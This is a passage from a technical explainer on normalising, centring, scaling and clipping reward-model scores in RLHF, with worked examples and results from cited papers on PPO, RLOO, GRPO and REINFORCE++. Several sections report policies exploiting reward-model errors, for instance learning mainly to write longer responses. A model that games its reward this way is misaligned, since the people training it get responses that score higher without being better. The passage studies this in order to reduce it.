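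Lower variance didn't always lead to worse results either. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance of the four reward models, at 0.405, yet it tied for the best result under RLOO and was clearly the best under GRPO. All four variances were at least moderate, however, so this doesn't contradict the finding about very low variance.

All four reward models had lower score variance on the Instruct policies than on the corresponding policies without instruction tuning. With GRM-Gemma-2-2B, for example, the variance was 0.261 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 0.500 for Llama-3.2-1B. A developer who measures the variance on an early version of a policy should therefore measure it again after further tuning.

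### Variance from noise and from length

An AI judge can give the same response a different score each time, and *ODRPO* (2026) finds that even capable judges do this. If each response is scored only once, this noise inflates the measured variance but doesn't help the policy learn which responses are better. *AgentOmnia* (2026) scores the same response repeatedly as one of its checks on a reward model, on the grounds that scoring noise enters the advantages and destabilises training.

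A developer can use the same check to subtract scoring noise from the within-prompt variance. If that variance is 0.5 and the average variance of repeated scores for one response is 0.3, only 0.2 reflects differences between responses. Ignoring the noise can make the policy worse. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), a GPT-2 policy ended up worse than its starting point in 29% of cases with ordinary training, but in 5% when the method accounted for uncertainty in the scores.

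*ReDit* appears to contradict this. It reports faster training after adding random noise to yes-or-no rewards, and cites the variance theorem as the explanation. But the noise is independent of the response and averages zero, so it doesn't change the true gradient, and the theorem concerns the variance of a fixed reward function. If the noise helps, it must do so in some other way, perhaps by interacting with GRPO's scaling.

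An ordinary reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so repeated scoring can't reveal its errors. On HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that five human ratings of each response accounted for 31% to 42% of the variance in reward models' scores across responses to the same prompt. The remaining variance isn't all reward model error, because human ratings are noisy. The variance that the ratings do explain may not all reflect quality, since one of the five measures verbosity.

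Length alone can account for most of the variance in scores. In the earlier example of eight scored responses, a linear fit on length explains 90% of the variance among the four responses to prompt A. A policy could learn quickly from these scores, but it might mainly learn to write longer responses.

### Why stretching the scores may not help

Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c², so it might seem an easy cure. But training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, and the multiplication enlarges the errors in that estimate as much as the gradient itself. It also enlarges any scoring noise. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change their results. They suggest sampling more responses per prompt, or training the reward model to leave wider gaps between good and bad responses. Nor can a single multiplier repair a reward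 model like their flattened one, whose gaps are too small on some prompts only. (Dividing by each group's standard deviation does even out the prompts, but it magnifies noise most where the real differences are smallest.)

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, tested a more elaborate method in nearly the same set-up, with Pythia policies, UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM as the ground truth. It spreads the scores in each group as far apart as a fixed range allows, while keeping their average unchanged and never reversing the order of two responses. The adjusted scores take at most three different values. With two public reward models and four runs of each configuration, the ground-truth score rose faster than under ordinary GRPO.

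The experiment shows that changing the relative spacing of the rewards can speed up training, but not that higher variance was the reason, because GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which largely cancels the extra variance. Take the earlier group of four responses with scores of 5, 6, 7 and 10, and suppose that they are equally likely and that the scale runs from 0 to 10. The method turns these scores into 0, 8, 10 and 10, which changes GRPO's advantages from −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60 to −1.70, 0.24, 0.73 and 0.73. Training now encourages the response that scored 6 instead of discouraging it, and no longer favours the best response over the second best.

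### Early speed and final quality

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, shows that a mistaken score can help the policy in the long run, even if it lowers the score variance. For example, a tabular policy might write a poor response 50% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and an excellent one 1%, with true qualities of 0, 0.6 and 1. If the scores are correct, the slope of the expected score is 0.145 for the mediocre response's logit and 0.007 for the excellent one's. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response about 20 times faster than towards the excellent one, and may then stay there for a very long time.

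If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at 0, the variance falls from 0.094 to 0.010, but only the excellent response's logit now rises. The policy starts more slowly but avoids the stall. Shang and colleagues prove that such a stall can last arbitrarily long, although their theory covers only a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy.

Ranking accuracy can also be modified to weight each mistake by how much it should harm training. The modified versions usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but some of the correlations were still weak. No single number measured before training yet reliably identifies the best reward model.

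A policy that improves quickly at first can later get worse. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer on their less accurate reward models, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner than it did under ArmoRM, and sometimes fell. The more accurate reward models usually reached a given ground-truth reward with less drift from the starting policy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N, but two of them soon made the policy worse under PPO as it exploited their errors. Choosing a reward model from a short trial run can therefore mean picking one that would do more harm in a full run.

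## Shifting and scaling scores with constants fixed before training

The simplest way to normalise a reward model is to score a fixed set of responses once, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores, and use

reward = (score − μ) / σ

for the whole run. Some recipes subtract μ and skip the division. Because the constants never change, a response that earns a reward of 1 at the first step would still earn 1 at the last, so a rise in the average reward reflects a change in the policy. (Methods that update the statistics during training lose this property.) The same two constants apply to every prompt, so they can't remove the prompt-specific offsets b(x).

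### How the early recipes chose their constants

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They normalised their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on responses from the original language model, to keep its scale consistent across training. In some runs they collected new comparisons as the policy improved and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from a new random final layer. Without normalisation, each version could have had a different zero point, and the rewards would have jumped whenever a new version replaced the old one.

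Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes how the original code shifts and scales scores. The reward model stores a gain g and a bias b, and outputs g × score + b. The code first sets g to 1 and b to 0 and measures the mean m and standard deviation s of the scores. It then sets g = 1/s and b = −m/s. If the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, g is 0.5 and b is −2.5, so a score of 7 becomes a reward of 1. The code runs this procedure both before and after training the reward model.

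Scaling the scores to a variance of 1 discards information about how strongly the reward model separates responses. A reward model that has learned little from its comparisons predicts nearly even odds for most pairs, so its scores lie close together. Dividing them by their small standard deviation gives them the same spread as the normalised scores of a well-trained reward model.

OpenAI's next two recipes only shifted the scores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set the average score of the human-written reference summaries in its Reddit dataset to 0. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, did the same with its labellers' demonstrations, on the grounds that shifts don't change the reward model's loss. Because the scores were not rescaled, a one-point gap kept its original meaning as a difference in log-odds.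 This choice of zero also makes the training curve easier to read. If the training prompts come from the same pool as the human answers, the offsets cancel on average, and a positive mean reward shows that the policy outscores the human writers.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) uses separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The reward comes from the safety model if the prompt carries a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15, and from the helpfulness model otherwise. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so Meta first reverses the sigmoid by computing log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chosen score. This turns scores of 0.99 and 0.999, which differ by only 0.009, into 4.6 and 6.9. Meta then whitens the results for stability and to balance them against the KL penalty. The penalty's coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. It is unclear from the paper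 whether Meta froze the whitening constants or recomputed them for each batch.

Whitening the combined scores does not put the two reward models on a common scale. On an untagged prompt, one response can get its reward from the safety model and another from the helpfulness model. A response with a safety score of 0.14 becomes −1.8, while a harmless but unhelpful one with a helpfulness score of 0.10 becomes −2.2. The unsafe response gets the higher reward, and no shared μ and σ can reverse that order. Shifting only one model's scores by a constant could reverse it, so the models' relative zero points matter.

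### Dividing by a constant changes β

In the earlier example of prompts A and B, the total standard deviation was 2.12 and the within-prompt standard deviation was 0.71. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, a score gap between two responses to the same prompt multiplies the odds of the better one by exp(gap/β). The table shows what happens to a one-point gap when β is 0.5.

| Divisor | Gap after division | Odds multiplier | Equivalent β for the raw scores |
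|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | e² = 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Total standard deviation, 2.12 | 0.47 | 2.6 | 1.06 |
| Within-prompt standard deviation, 0.71 | 1.41 | 16.9 | 0.35 |

If β is 0.5 in all three cases and the starting policy gives the two responses equal probability, the better one ends up with 88% of their combined probability when the scores are not divided, 72% when they are divided by 2.12, and 94% when they are divided by 0.71.

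Dividing by the total standard deviation also makes the scaled scores depend on the arbitrary offsets. Adding 4 to every score on prompt B would lower the divisor to 0.71 and raise the odds multiplier from 2.6 to 16.9. Adding a new category of prompts to the calibration set can have a similar effect. A developer who wants the same β to work for several reward models should therefore divide by the within-prompt standard deviation, measured on the starting policy's responses.

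The blog post *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* uses the same algebra to argue that normalisation is unnecessary. If normalising multiplies the scores by w and adds a constant, raw scores with a KL coefficient of β give the same result as normalised scores with a coefficient of wβ, provided that the value function adapts. (The post prints the relation between the two coefficients the wrong way round.) PPO implementations usually also whiten the advantages, which cancels the remaining factor of w. The argument is correct, but it relies on retuning β for each reward model, which normalisation is meant to avoid.

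In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also made the scale matter less by automatically adjusting β to hold the policy at a chosen KL divergence from the original model. Their controller can change β by at most 2% per update, so it would need about 38 of the roughly 2,000 to 4,000 updates in a run to compensate for a division by 2.12. They introduced it because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Their reward models already had unit variance, so normalising the scale does not by itself guarantee a predictable divergence.

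The odds multipliers describe the optimum, which many runs never approach. With a β of 0.05, a one-point gap multiplies the odds by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, and dividing the scores by 2.12 reduces this to about 12,000. In both cases, the optimum puts almost all the probability on the better response. In runs that never approach it, the scale mainly affects how strongly the KL penalty resists each update.

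### Why a constant shift can matter

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the optimal policy, but the shift can be large. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work, reports on reward models of three sizes, each trained with four random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their scores on a validation set, with the variation between seeds after the ± sign.

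| Reward model size | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 1.66 ± 0.09 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 1.36 ± 0.21 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 1.91 ± 0.08 |

The mean score varies between seeds about ten times as much as the standard deviation does, or more. This is expected, because the loss determines the scale of the scores but not their zero point. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, changing the seed typically moves the mean by more than one standard deviation of the scores.

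RLOO and GRPO cancel such a shift exactly. Under PPO, the damage depends on how the value function starts out.

Ziegler and colleagues' code starts the final layer of the value function at zero, so it initially predicts 0 everywhere. This works well if the rewards average 0, but causes a problem if, for example, every response scores about 10. PPO usually computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation, which passes the prediction error at the end of the response back to earlier tokens, shrinking it by a factor λ at each step. With λ at 0.95, as in Huang and colleagues' runs, and ignoring the KL penalty, the last token of a 53-token response gets an advantage of 10 and the first gets 0.7. Whitening subtracts the average advantage, 3.5, which leaves the late tokens positive and the early ones negative. The first updates therefore make the final tokens more likely, including the end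 marker, regardless of quality. If the scores average −10, the signs reverse and the policy learns to avoid ending its responses. The effect fades as the value function learns the true average score, but the policy has already changed by then.

Both of OpenAI's later recipes initialise the value function by copying the reward model's parameters. A shift then does no harm as long as the copy includes it. Huang and colleagues put the constant in the bias of the reward model's final layer, so it is copied automatically. If the training code instead subtracts the constant outside the network, the value function starts out wrong by that amount. Even a correct copy gives only a rough initial estimate of value, because the reward model learns to score only at the end marker. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, its outputs on earlier tokens fell as low as −7.0, while the final score was 0.65.

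Fixed penalties cause a more lasting problem. Ziegler and colleagues wanted each continuation to have a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and gave a reward of −1 to any without one. Because the starting policy's scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, this penalty is one standard deviation below their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of acceptable continuations would score lower than the penalty. Huang and colleagues similarly replace the score with −1 when a summary has no end marker.

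A shift in the scores changes how severe this penalty is. A 2.8-billion-parameter reward model whose mean was one seed-to-seed standard deviation below the average would give a typical response about −1.5, so an unfinished summary would score higher than a typical finished one. Centring on the reference summaries reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because individual prompts have their own offsets. For one Reddit post in Huang and colleagues' paper, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave the supervised policy's summary −3.4 and the human reference −1.7. If that model had supplied the training rewards, a summary without an end marker would have scored higher than both.

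Subtracting a penalty from an unfinished response's score, instead of replacing the score with a fixed value, has the same effect regardless of any shift. But it still relies on the original score, and the reward model never learned to score unfinished responses reliably. A developer who prefers a fixed value can check on the audit set that it falls below the scores of nearly all finished responses to the same prompt. In either case, the penalty has to suit the scale of the rewards, so the developer needs to check it again after any division by σ.

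### Centring during reward model training

A developer can also remove much of the offset while training the reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small penalty to the usual loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)².

Here σ is the sigmoid function, r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and η is a small positive number. (The paper's formula adds the term to an objective that training maximises, but the text makes clear that the term is a penalty.) With η at 0.01, a pair that scores 7 and 5 has a penalty of 1.44, about eleven times its ordinary loss of 0.13. Lowering both scores by 6 gives 1 and −1, which removes the penalty without changing the gap between the scores.

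This penalty acts on each prompt separately, so unlike a constant subtracted afterwards, it can fix the offsets b(x) that the comparisons leave undetermined. When a prompt has more than two ranked responses, the penalty also pulls their scores slightly closer together. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 are already centred, but two of the three pairs have nonzero sums, which the penalty shrinks. The centring applies to the responses in the preference data, so the scores of a policy that writes much better or worse responses will not average zero.

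Eisenstein and colleagues needed the penalty because they combined five reward models, hoping that the errors of one would show up as disagreement with the others. Taking the median or the minimum of several scores makes sense only if the models share a zero point on each prompt. Suppose that models 1 and 2 prefer response A and model 3 mistakenly prefers response B:

| | A, centred | B, centred | A, with offsets | B, with offsets |
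|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (offset +10) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Model 2 (offset −10) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −9.5 | −10.5 |
| Model 3 (no offset) | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

With centred scores, the median ranks A above B, as most of the models do. With the offsets, the median is always model 3's score, so it ranks B above A, and the minimum is always model 2's score. The offsets cancel in the mean here, but any that didn't would shift A and B equally and leave the gap between them unchanged.

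Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't need this adjustment because their zero point is not arbitrary. Centring also doesn't help with errors that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when reward models were combined, the policy exploited errors less but did not stop exploiting them.

### What open libraries do

Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used training library, leaves the scores unchanged by default. Its PPO trainer, now in the library's experimental section, does not whiten rewards or penalise a missing end marker, and sets the KL coefficient to 0.05, according to the *PPO Trainer* documentation. If enabled, the end-marker penalty is subtracted from the score instead of replacing it. The trainer has no setting for a fixed mean and standard deviation, so a developer who wants them must build them into the reward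 model. TRL's reward model trainer offers the centring penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues. As of April 2025, the *TRL documentation* listed this penalty as off by default and used a coefficient of 0.01 in its example.

By contrast, *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRLHF, another open library, as one of the libraries that subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, both measured beforehand on a calibration set such as the preference data. Responses in preference data often come from several language models, so their scores may be more spread out than those of the starting policy. If so, dividing by their standard deviation shrinks the gaps between the policy's scores more than intended. Moving a reward model and its β from one library to the other can therefore change the result even when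 every listed hyperparameter is the same.

### When each part of a response gets its own reward

A single pair of constants can fail badly when the reward model scores segments of a response. Yin, Yang and colleagues trained such a model for PPO, starting a new segment wherever the supervised model is uncertain about the next token, so that each segment is roughly a phrase. The policy maximises the sum of the segments' normalised scores.

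With T segments, subtracting μ from each one changes the total to

Σ(r_t − μ)/σ = (Σr_t − Tμ)/σ.

The term Tμ depends on the response, so the shift is no longer harmless. A positive μ penalises the policy for each extra segment, and a negative μ rewards it. The effect also depends on a segment's position. Yin, Yang and colleagues found that opening segments, which are often greetings, tend to score low. Global normalisation made their rewards strongly negative, which discouraged the policy from writing them and produced what they call an "impolite LM".

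Their solution makes both constants depend on the segment's relative position p, which is its index divided by T. They scored the segments in 60,000 samples from a preference dataset, computed the mean and standard deviation at each position, and fitted two straight lines in log p:

Mean(p) = w₁ log p + b₁ and Std(p) = w₂ log p + b₂.

These lines stay fixed during training. Each segment's reward is its score minus Mean(p), divided by Std(p), so a segment that is typical for its position earns about zero. Adding a typical segment should therefore bring little gain or loss.

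The researchers compared four versions on Phi3-mini Instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The table also includes the starting policy and ordinary PPO with one score per response. Arena-Hard measures the win rate against an older GPT-4 on 500 difficult requests.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | AlpacaEval 2, average length (characters) | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
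| None (starting policy) | 18.9% | 1,473 | 25.1% |
| One score per response | 27.1% | 2,164 | 31.3% |
| Segments, no normalisation | 19.6% | 2,446 | 29.9% |
| Segments, one global mean and deviation | 17.3% | 2,420 | 31.3% |
| Segments, constants from the last segment | 20.3% | 2,551 | 29.2% |
| Segments, position-dependent constants | 31.1% | 2,257 | 34.0% |

With one global mean and deviation, the policy ended up below its starting point on AlpacaEval 2. Position-dependent constants raised its win rate there by almost 14 points, but the gain on Arena-Hard was only 2.7 points. Global constants were worse than no normalisation on AlpacaEval 2 and better on Arena-Hard, so it's unclear from this experiment whether they are better than none. The experiment covers one small model and reports no variation between runs, but position-dependent constants had a large advantage on AlpacaEval 2 and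 led to shorter responses than the other segment-level versions.

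## Normalising, clipping and bounding rewards during training

The reward mean and standard deviation measured before training can become inaccurate as the policy changes. Many training libraries therefore compute them from the policy's current responses, and some also limit how large a reward can get. The effect of either operation depends on whether the library applies it to the reward model's score alone, the score plus the KL penalty, or the advantage.

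Suppose response A scores 1 point more than response B but has drifted further from the starting policy, so its KL penalty is 0.5 higher and its overall lead is 0.5. Dividing only the scores by 4 shrinks A's lead in score to 0.25, which is less than the extra penalty, so training now favours B. Dividing the sum of score and penalty by 4 leaves A ahead by 0.125. Dividing the score alone by s therefore acts like multiplying β by s, just as it does with constants fixed in advance, whereas dividing the sum leaves β unchanged. Dividing every advantage by the same number changes only the size of the update.

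### How the common methods compute the reward

Running normalisation acts on the score alone. The training code computes the mean and standard deviation of each batch of scores, averages them over recent batches to get μ and σ, and uses

reward = (score − μ) / σ.

Running normalisation subtracts the mean score μ and divides by the standard deviation σ before the KL penalty is subtracted. As the policy improves, μ rises, so the same response earns less. A score of 5 becomes a reward of 1 when μ is 3 and σ is 2, but 0 once μ has risen to 5. The average normalised reward stays near zero, so developers have to follow the raw scores to see progress. Changes in σ can also alter the relative strength of the KL penalty. If the policy's responses become more alike and σ falls from 2 to 1, the penalty becomes half as strong relative to the raw scores.

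Minibatch whitening without mean shift acts on the score plus the KL penalty. PPO gives every token a reward r_t, which is the KL penalty for that token, plus the score if the token is the last one. Huang and colleagues describe an optional step from OpenAI's original code that computes the mean m and standard deviation s of these token rewards and replaces each one with

(r_t − m)/s + m.

Adding m back keeps the average reward unchanged. *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* also argues against this step, on the grounds that the value function absorbs any added constant. But the formula adds m − m/s to every token's reward, so the total reward depends on the response's length.

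For example, if responses of 50 tokens all score 5 and there is no KL penalty, the mean token reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so each token gets an extra −0.043. A 60-token response with the same score then receives 0.43 less than a 50-token one. If the responses scored −5 instead, each extra token would add 0.043. The value function can predict how many tokens remain on average, but it cannot cancel the difference in reward between stopping and continuing.

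Batch-wide normalisation of the advantage is the central idea of Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*. Their method has no value function. In its simplest form, it samples one response per prompt and computes

A_t = score − β × (KL penalties from token t to the end),

normalised A_t = (A_t − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation).

The division scales the score and the KL penalty together, which preserves their balance. A variant that samples several responses per prompt first subtracts the average reward of each prompt's group, then normalises over the batch. It keeps the KL penalty as a separate loss term, so dividing by the batch standard deviation changes the balance, but by the same factor for every prompt.

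GRPO computes both statistics within each prompt's group:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Since the KL penalty is usually a separate term here as well, the effective β relative to the raw scores is β times the group's standard deviation. It therefore differs from prompt to prompt.

The table shows these methods applied to one batch of three prompts, without the KL penalty or ε. Prompts A and B are from the earlier example, and prompt C has four nearly tied responses.

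| Prompt | Scores | Batch mean, batch deviation | Group mean, batch deviation | Group mean, group deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 0.17, 0.67, 0.67, 1.18 | −1.73, 0, 0, 1.73 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| B | 0, 1, 1, 2 | −1.86, −1.35, −1.35, −0.85 | −1.73, 0, 0, 1.73 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| C | 5.00, 5.01, 5.01, 5.02 | 0.67, 0.68, 0.68, 0.68 | −0.02, 0, 0, 0.02 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

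Using the batch mean as the baseline encourages even the worst response to A and discourages even the best response to B. These effects average out over many samples, but they add noise. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) reports this problem in a search task, where query difficulty dominated the advantages under batch normalisation and training achieved almost nothing. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation worked best there.

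Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives A and C identical advantages, although the reward gaps on A are 100 times larger. If the reward model's errors are around 0.01, the ranking on C may be due to chance, yet it moves the policy as much as the real differences on A do.

### Should training divide by the group's deviation?

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) illustrates the objection with a simple model in which each score is the response's true value plus noise. The variance within a group is then the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise. If the noise variance is 0.01, noise accounts for 2% of the total on a prompt whose true values have a variance of 0.5, and 99% on a prompt whose true values have a variance of 0.0001. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both prompts the same influence.

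*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the error in a prompt's estimated gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Division scales a single prompt's signal and noise alike, so it doesn't make that prompt's gradient any less reliable. It does harm when prompts are mixed, because the noisy ones gain weight at the expense of the informative ones.

In a group of N responses, no normalised advantage can exceed √(N − 1), or about 2.65 for eight responses. When the rewards are nearly equal, their differences shrink along with the standard deviation. Hu and colleagues give a different reason, that the advantage will "explode" in such a group, but this is mistaken.

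The estimate is biased because each response's reward affects the standard deviation it is divided by. An unusually good response raises that standard deviation, which reduces its own advantage. In a batch of 1,000 or more responses, a single response hardly affects the standard deviation, so the bias nearly disappears.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies another bias that affects pass-or-fail rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but does not remove it. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the true advantage of a correct answer is 9.9 standard deviations, but the estimate from a group of eight answers cannot exceed 2.65. Training therefore underestimates the advantage of correct answers on hard problems and overestimates it on very easy ones.

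Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the policy's objective. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that dividing by a batch-wide constant leaves the optimum unchanged, while group-level division multiplies each prompt's objective by a different factor. If improving on one prompt makes the policy worse on another, those factors affect which prompt it favours. Subtracting the group mean doesn't distort the objective this way. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that it equals RLOO multiplied by a constant, which is 3/4 for groups of four.

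Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) make the best argument for dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They treat the division as an automatic step size. When the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds on a problem, its success rate responds weakly to changes in the parameters, so a larger step is safe. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's objective near the current policy is at most proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. A standard rule in optimisation sets the step size to one over the curvature, and dividing by the standard deviation does roughly that.

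Under their assumptions, GRPO has a better convergence bound than the same method without division by the standard deviation if the average within-prompt standard deviation is below 0.4. A 0-or-1 reward has a standard deviation of 0.4 when the success rate is 20% or 80%. In their mathematics experiments, dividing by the within-prompt standard deviation beat both no normalisation and batch-wide normalisation with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the three were statistically indistinguishable with a 7-billion-parameter model.

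The proof assumes exact gradients and correct 0-or-1 rewards, so it leaves out the noise that the objection is about. With such rewards, low variance means the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. But low variance in a reward model's scores may only mean that the model doesn't distinguish between the responses, in which case a larger step is a mistake.

The deviation also varies much less when rewards are 0 or 1. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, it can only range from 0.33 to 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) notes that this keeps the scaling within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. With fractional rewards, the scaling can magnify a tiny difference many times over. The paper trains a recommender whose reward is the share of people who named an item. With 40 people, an item that one person named can get the same advantage as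 an item that all 40 named, if each is the only success in its group. One such run diverged after about 850 steps, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. But a smaller model with length control trained normally, and dividing by the group's deviation helped it.

In experiments with learned rewards, GRPO has mostly done better without dividing by the standard deviation of rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing the division raised GRPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its creative-writing win rate on Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. It also raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rates of two variants that rewarded diversity as well, by 3.5 and 5.3 points. On mathematics with 0-or-1 rewards, the division made little difference.

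*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without the division. But the comparison replaced the division with multiplication by 6, so the groups with the widest gaps got larger updates than before. The paper measured success by the training reward itself, which doesn't show that the responses were better.

*GDPO* (2026) reports the clearest failure from removing the division. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Average accuracy was about the same with and without division (30.2% and 29.3%), but the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 76% to 0% without it. When several rewards are added together, the group deviation affects how much each one counts, so removing it can require new weights. *GDPO* instead normalises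 each reward separately before adding them, which brought correct formatting to 81%.

Hu and colleagues' comparisons are harder to interpret. On a chat benchmark, REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt scored 46.7, against 46.8 for GRPO with four, and its responses were slightly shorter. On mathematics with software tools, the group-mean variant averaged 24.1%, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO, but it also used a different estimate of the KL penalty. Hu and colleagues also tested overfitting by training on only 30 competition problems. GRPO scored 95% on those problems and 0% on the following year's, while REINFORCE++ scored 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, GRPO scored 0.4% on the new problems and REINFORCE++ scored 40%.

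Hu and colleagues also cite three later projects that preferred the batch deviation, including *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) and a 16,000 GPU-hour study that found it "slightly superior". *Magistral* (2025) compared group, minibatch and no normalisation for its reasoning model and found no significant difference in evaluation results or the growth of response length.

For a reward model with continuous scores, subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation is therefore the safer default. This removes each prompt's offset and gives little weight to prompts whose responses have nearly equal scores. The choice matters less when rewards are 0 or 1.

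### Conflicting early results

Experiments from 2023 and 2024 appear to disagree about whether normalisation helps, partly because they tested different operations.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*) trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with PPO and found that dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, without subtracting a mean, had no visible effect. Those runs probably had no KL penalty, since the penalty was tested separately. If so, the result is unsurprising, because there was no penalty to balance against the scale of the rewards.

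They had more success with normalising and clipping together:

reward = clip((score − mean)/deviation, −δ, δ),

where clip replaces any value beyond ±δ with the nearest limit. This made training more stable, but even with δ at 0.3, the measures they used to detect collapse kept rising, which suggested that a longer run would still fail. Looser limits led to higher rewards late in training, but not to better results in human evaluation. Their final recipe normalises and clips the scores with historical statistics and then adds a KL penalty, which they found critical for long runs.

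Running normalisation looked more useful in *A Long Way to Go*, where Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). Language models judged the responses to 500 test prompts per dataset. Lengths are average tokens per response.

| Dataset | Length before training | Length after standard PPO | Length with running normalisation | Win rate against standard PPO |
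|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 128 | 49% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 249 | 46% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 82 | 41% |

On WebGPT, normalisation removed most of the increase in length with almost no drop in win rate, although responses were still 28% longer than before training. On the other two datasets, it shortened responses less and lowered the win rate by a statistically significant amount.

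Normalisation may have worked here mainly by weakening the optimisation. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.40 instead of 0.70. Tripling the KL coefficient had a similar effect, with a gain of 0.39 and an average length of 120 tokens, though the win rate was lower, at 45%. Singhal and colleagues found that length accounted for a similar share of the improvement in score under these interventions. This is expected, since shifting and scaling a score can't separate quality from length.

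Huang and colleagues tested minibatch whitening without mean shift in their summarisation experiments. Whitening produced shorter summaries that the judge preferred less often, but summaries of equal length did about equally well with and without it. The constant that this whitening leaves on each token's reward could explain the shorter summaries. It acts as a small length penalty once training has made the average token reward positive, with a standard deviation below 1.

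### Clipping the score

Clipping limits how much the policy can gain from an extreme score. *ODIN* (2024), which also proposes a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length, tests the form

reward = clip(score, −c, c) − KL penalty.

With the clipping threshold c set to 2, scores of 3 and 8 both become 2, so the policy gets no extra reward for a response that scores 8 instead of 3. The KL penalty is not clipped, so it keeps growing as the policy drifts from the reference model.

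Clipping rewards to the range [−c, c] is suitable only if zero is a sensible midpoint for the scores. If a reward model's scores average −30 and all fall below −c, every response gets −c and the policy learns nothing from the scores. Subtracting one constant from all the scores may not be enough, because offsets differ between prompts and every response to a high-offset prompt can still score above c. Subtracting a reference score for each prompt before clipping avoids this.

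*ODIN* trained policies with many combinations of c, learning rate, KL coefficient and other settings, then compared the best win scores at each response length. Some values of c beat unclipped PPO at lengths close to the starting policy's. With ReMax, an algorithm that uses the reward of the policy's most likely response as its baseline, a threshold of 1 was strict enough to hinder learning. With clipping on, changing the KL coefficient made little difference near the starting length. The paper found no simple rule for choosing c and concluded that clipping needs careful tuning.

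### Preference As Reward

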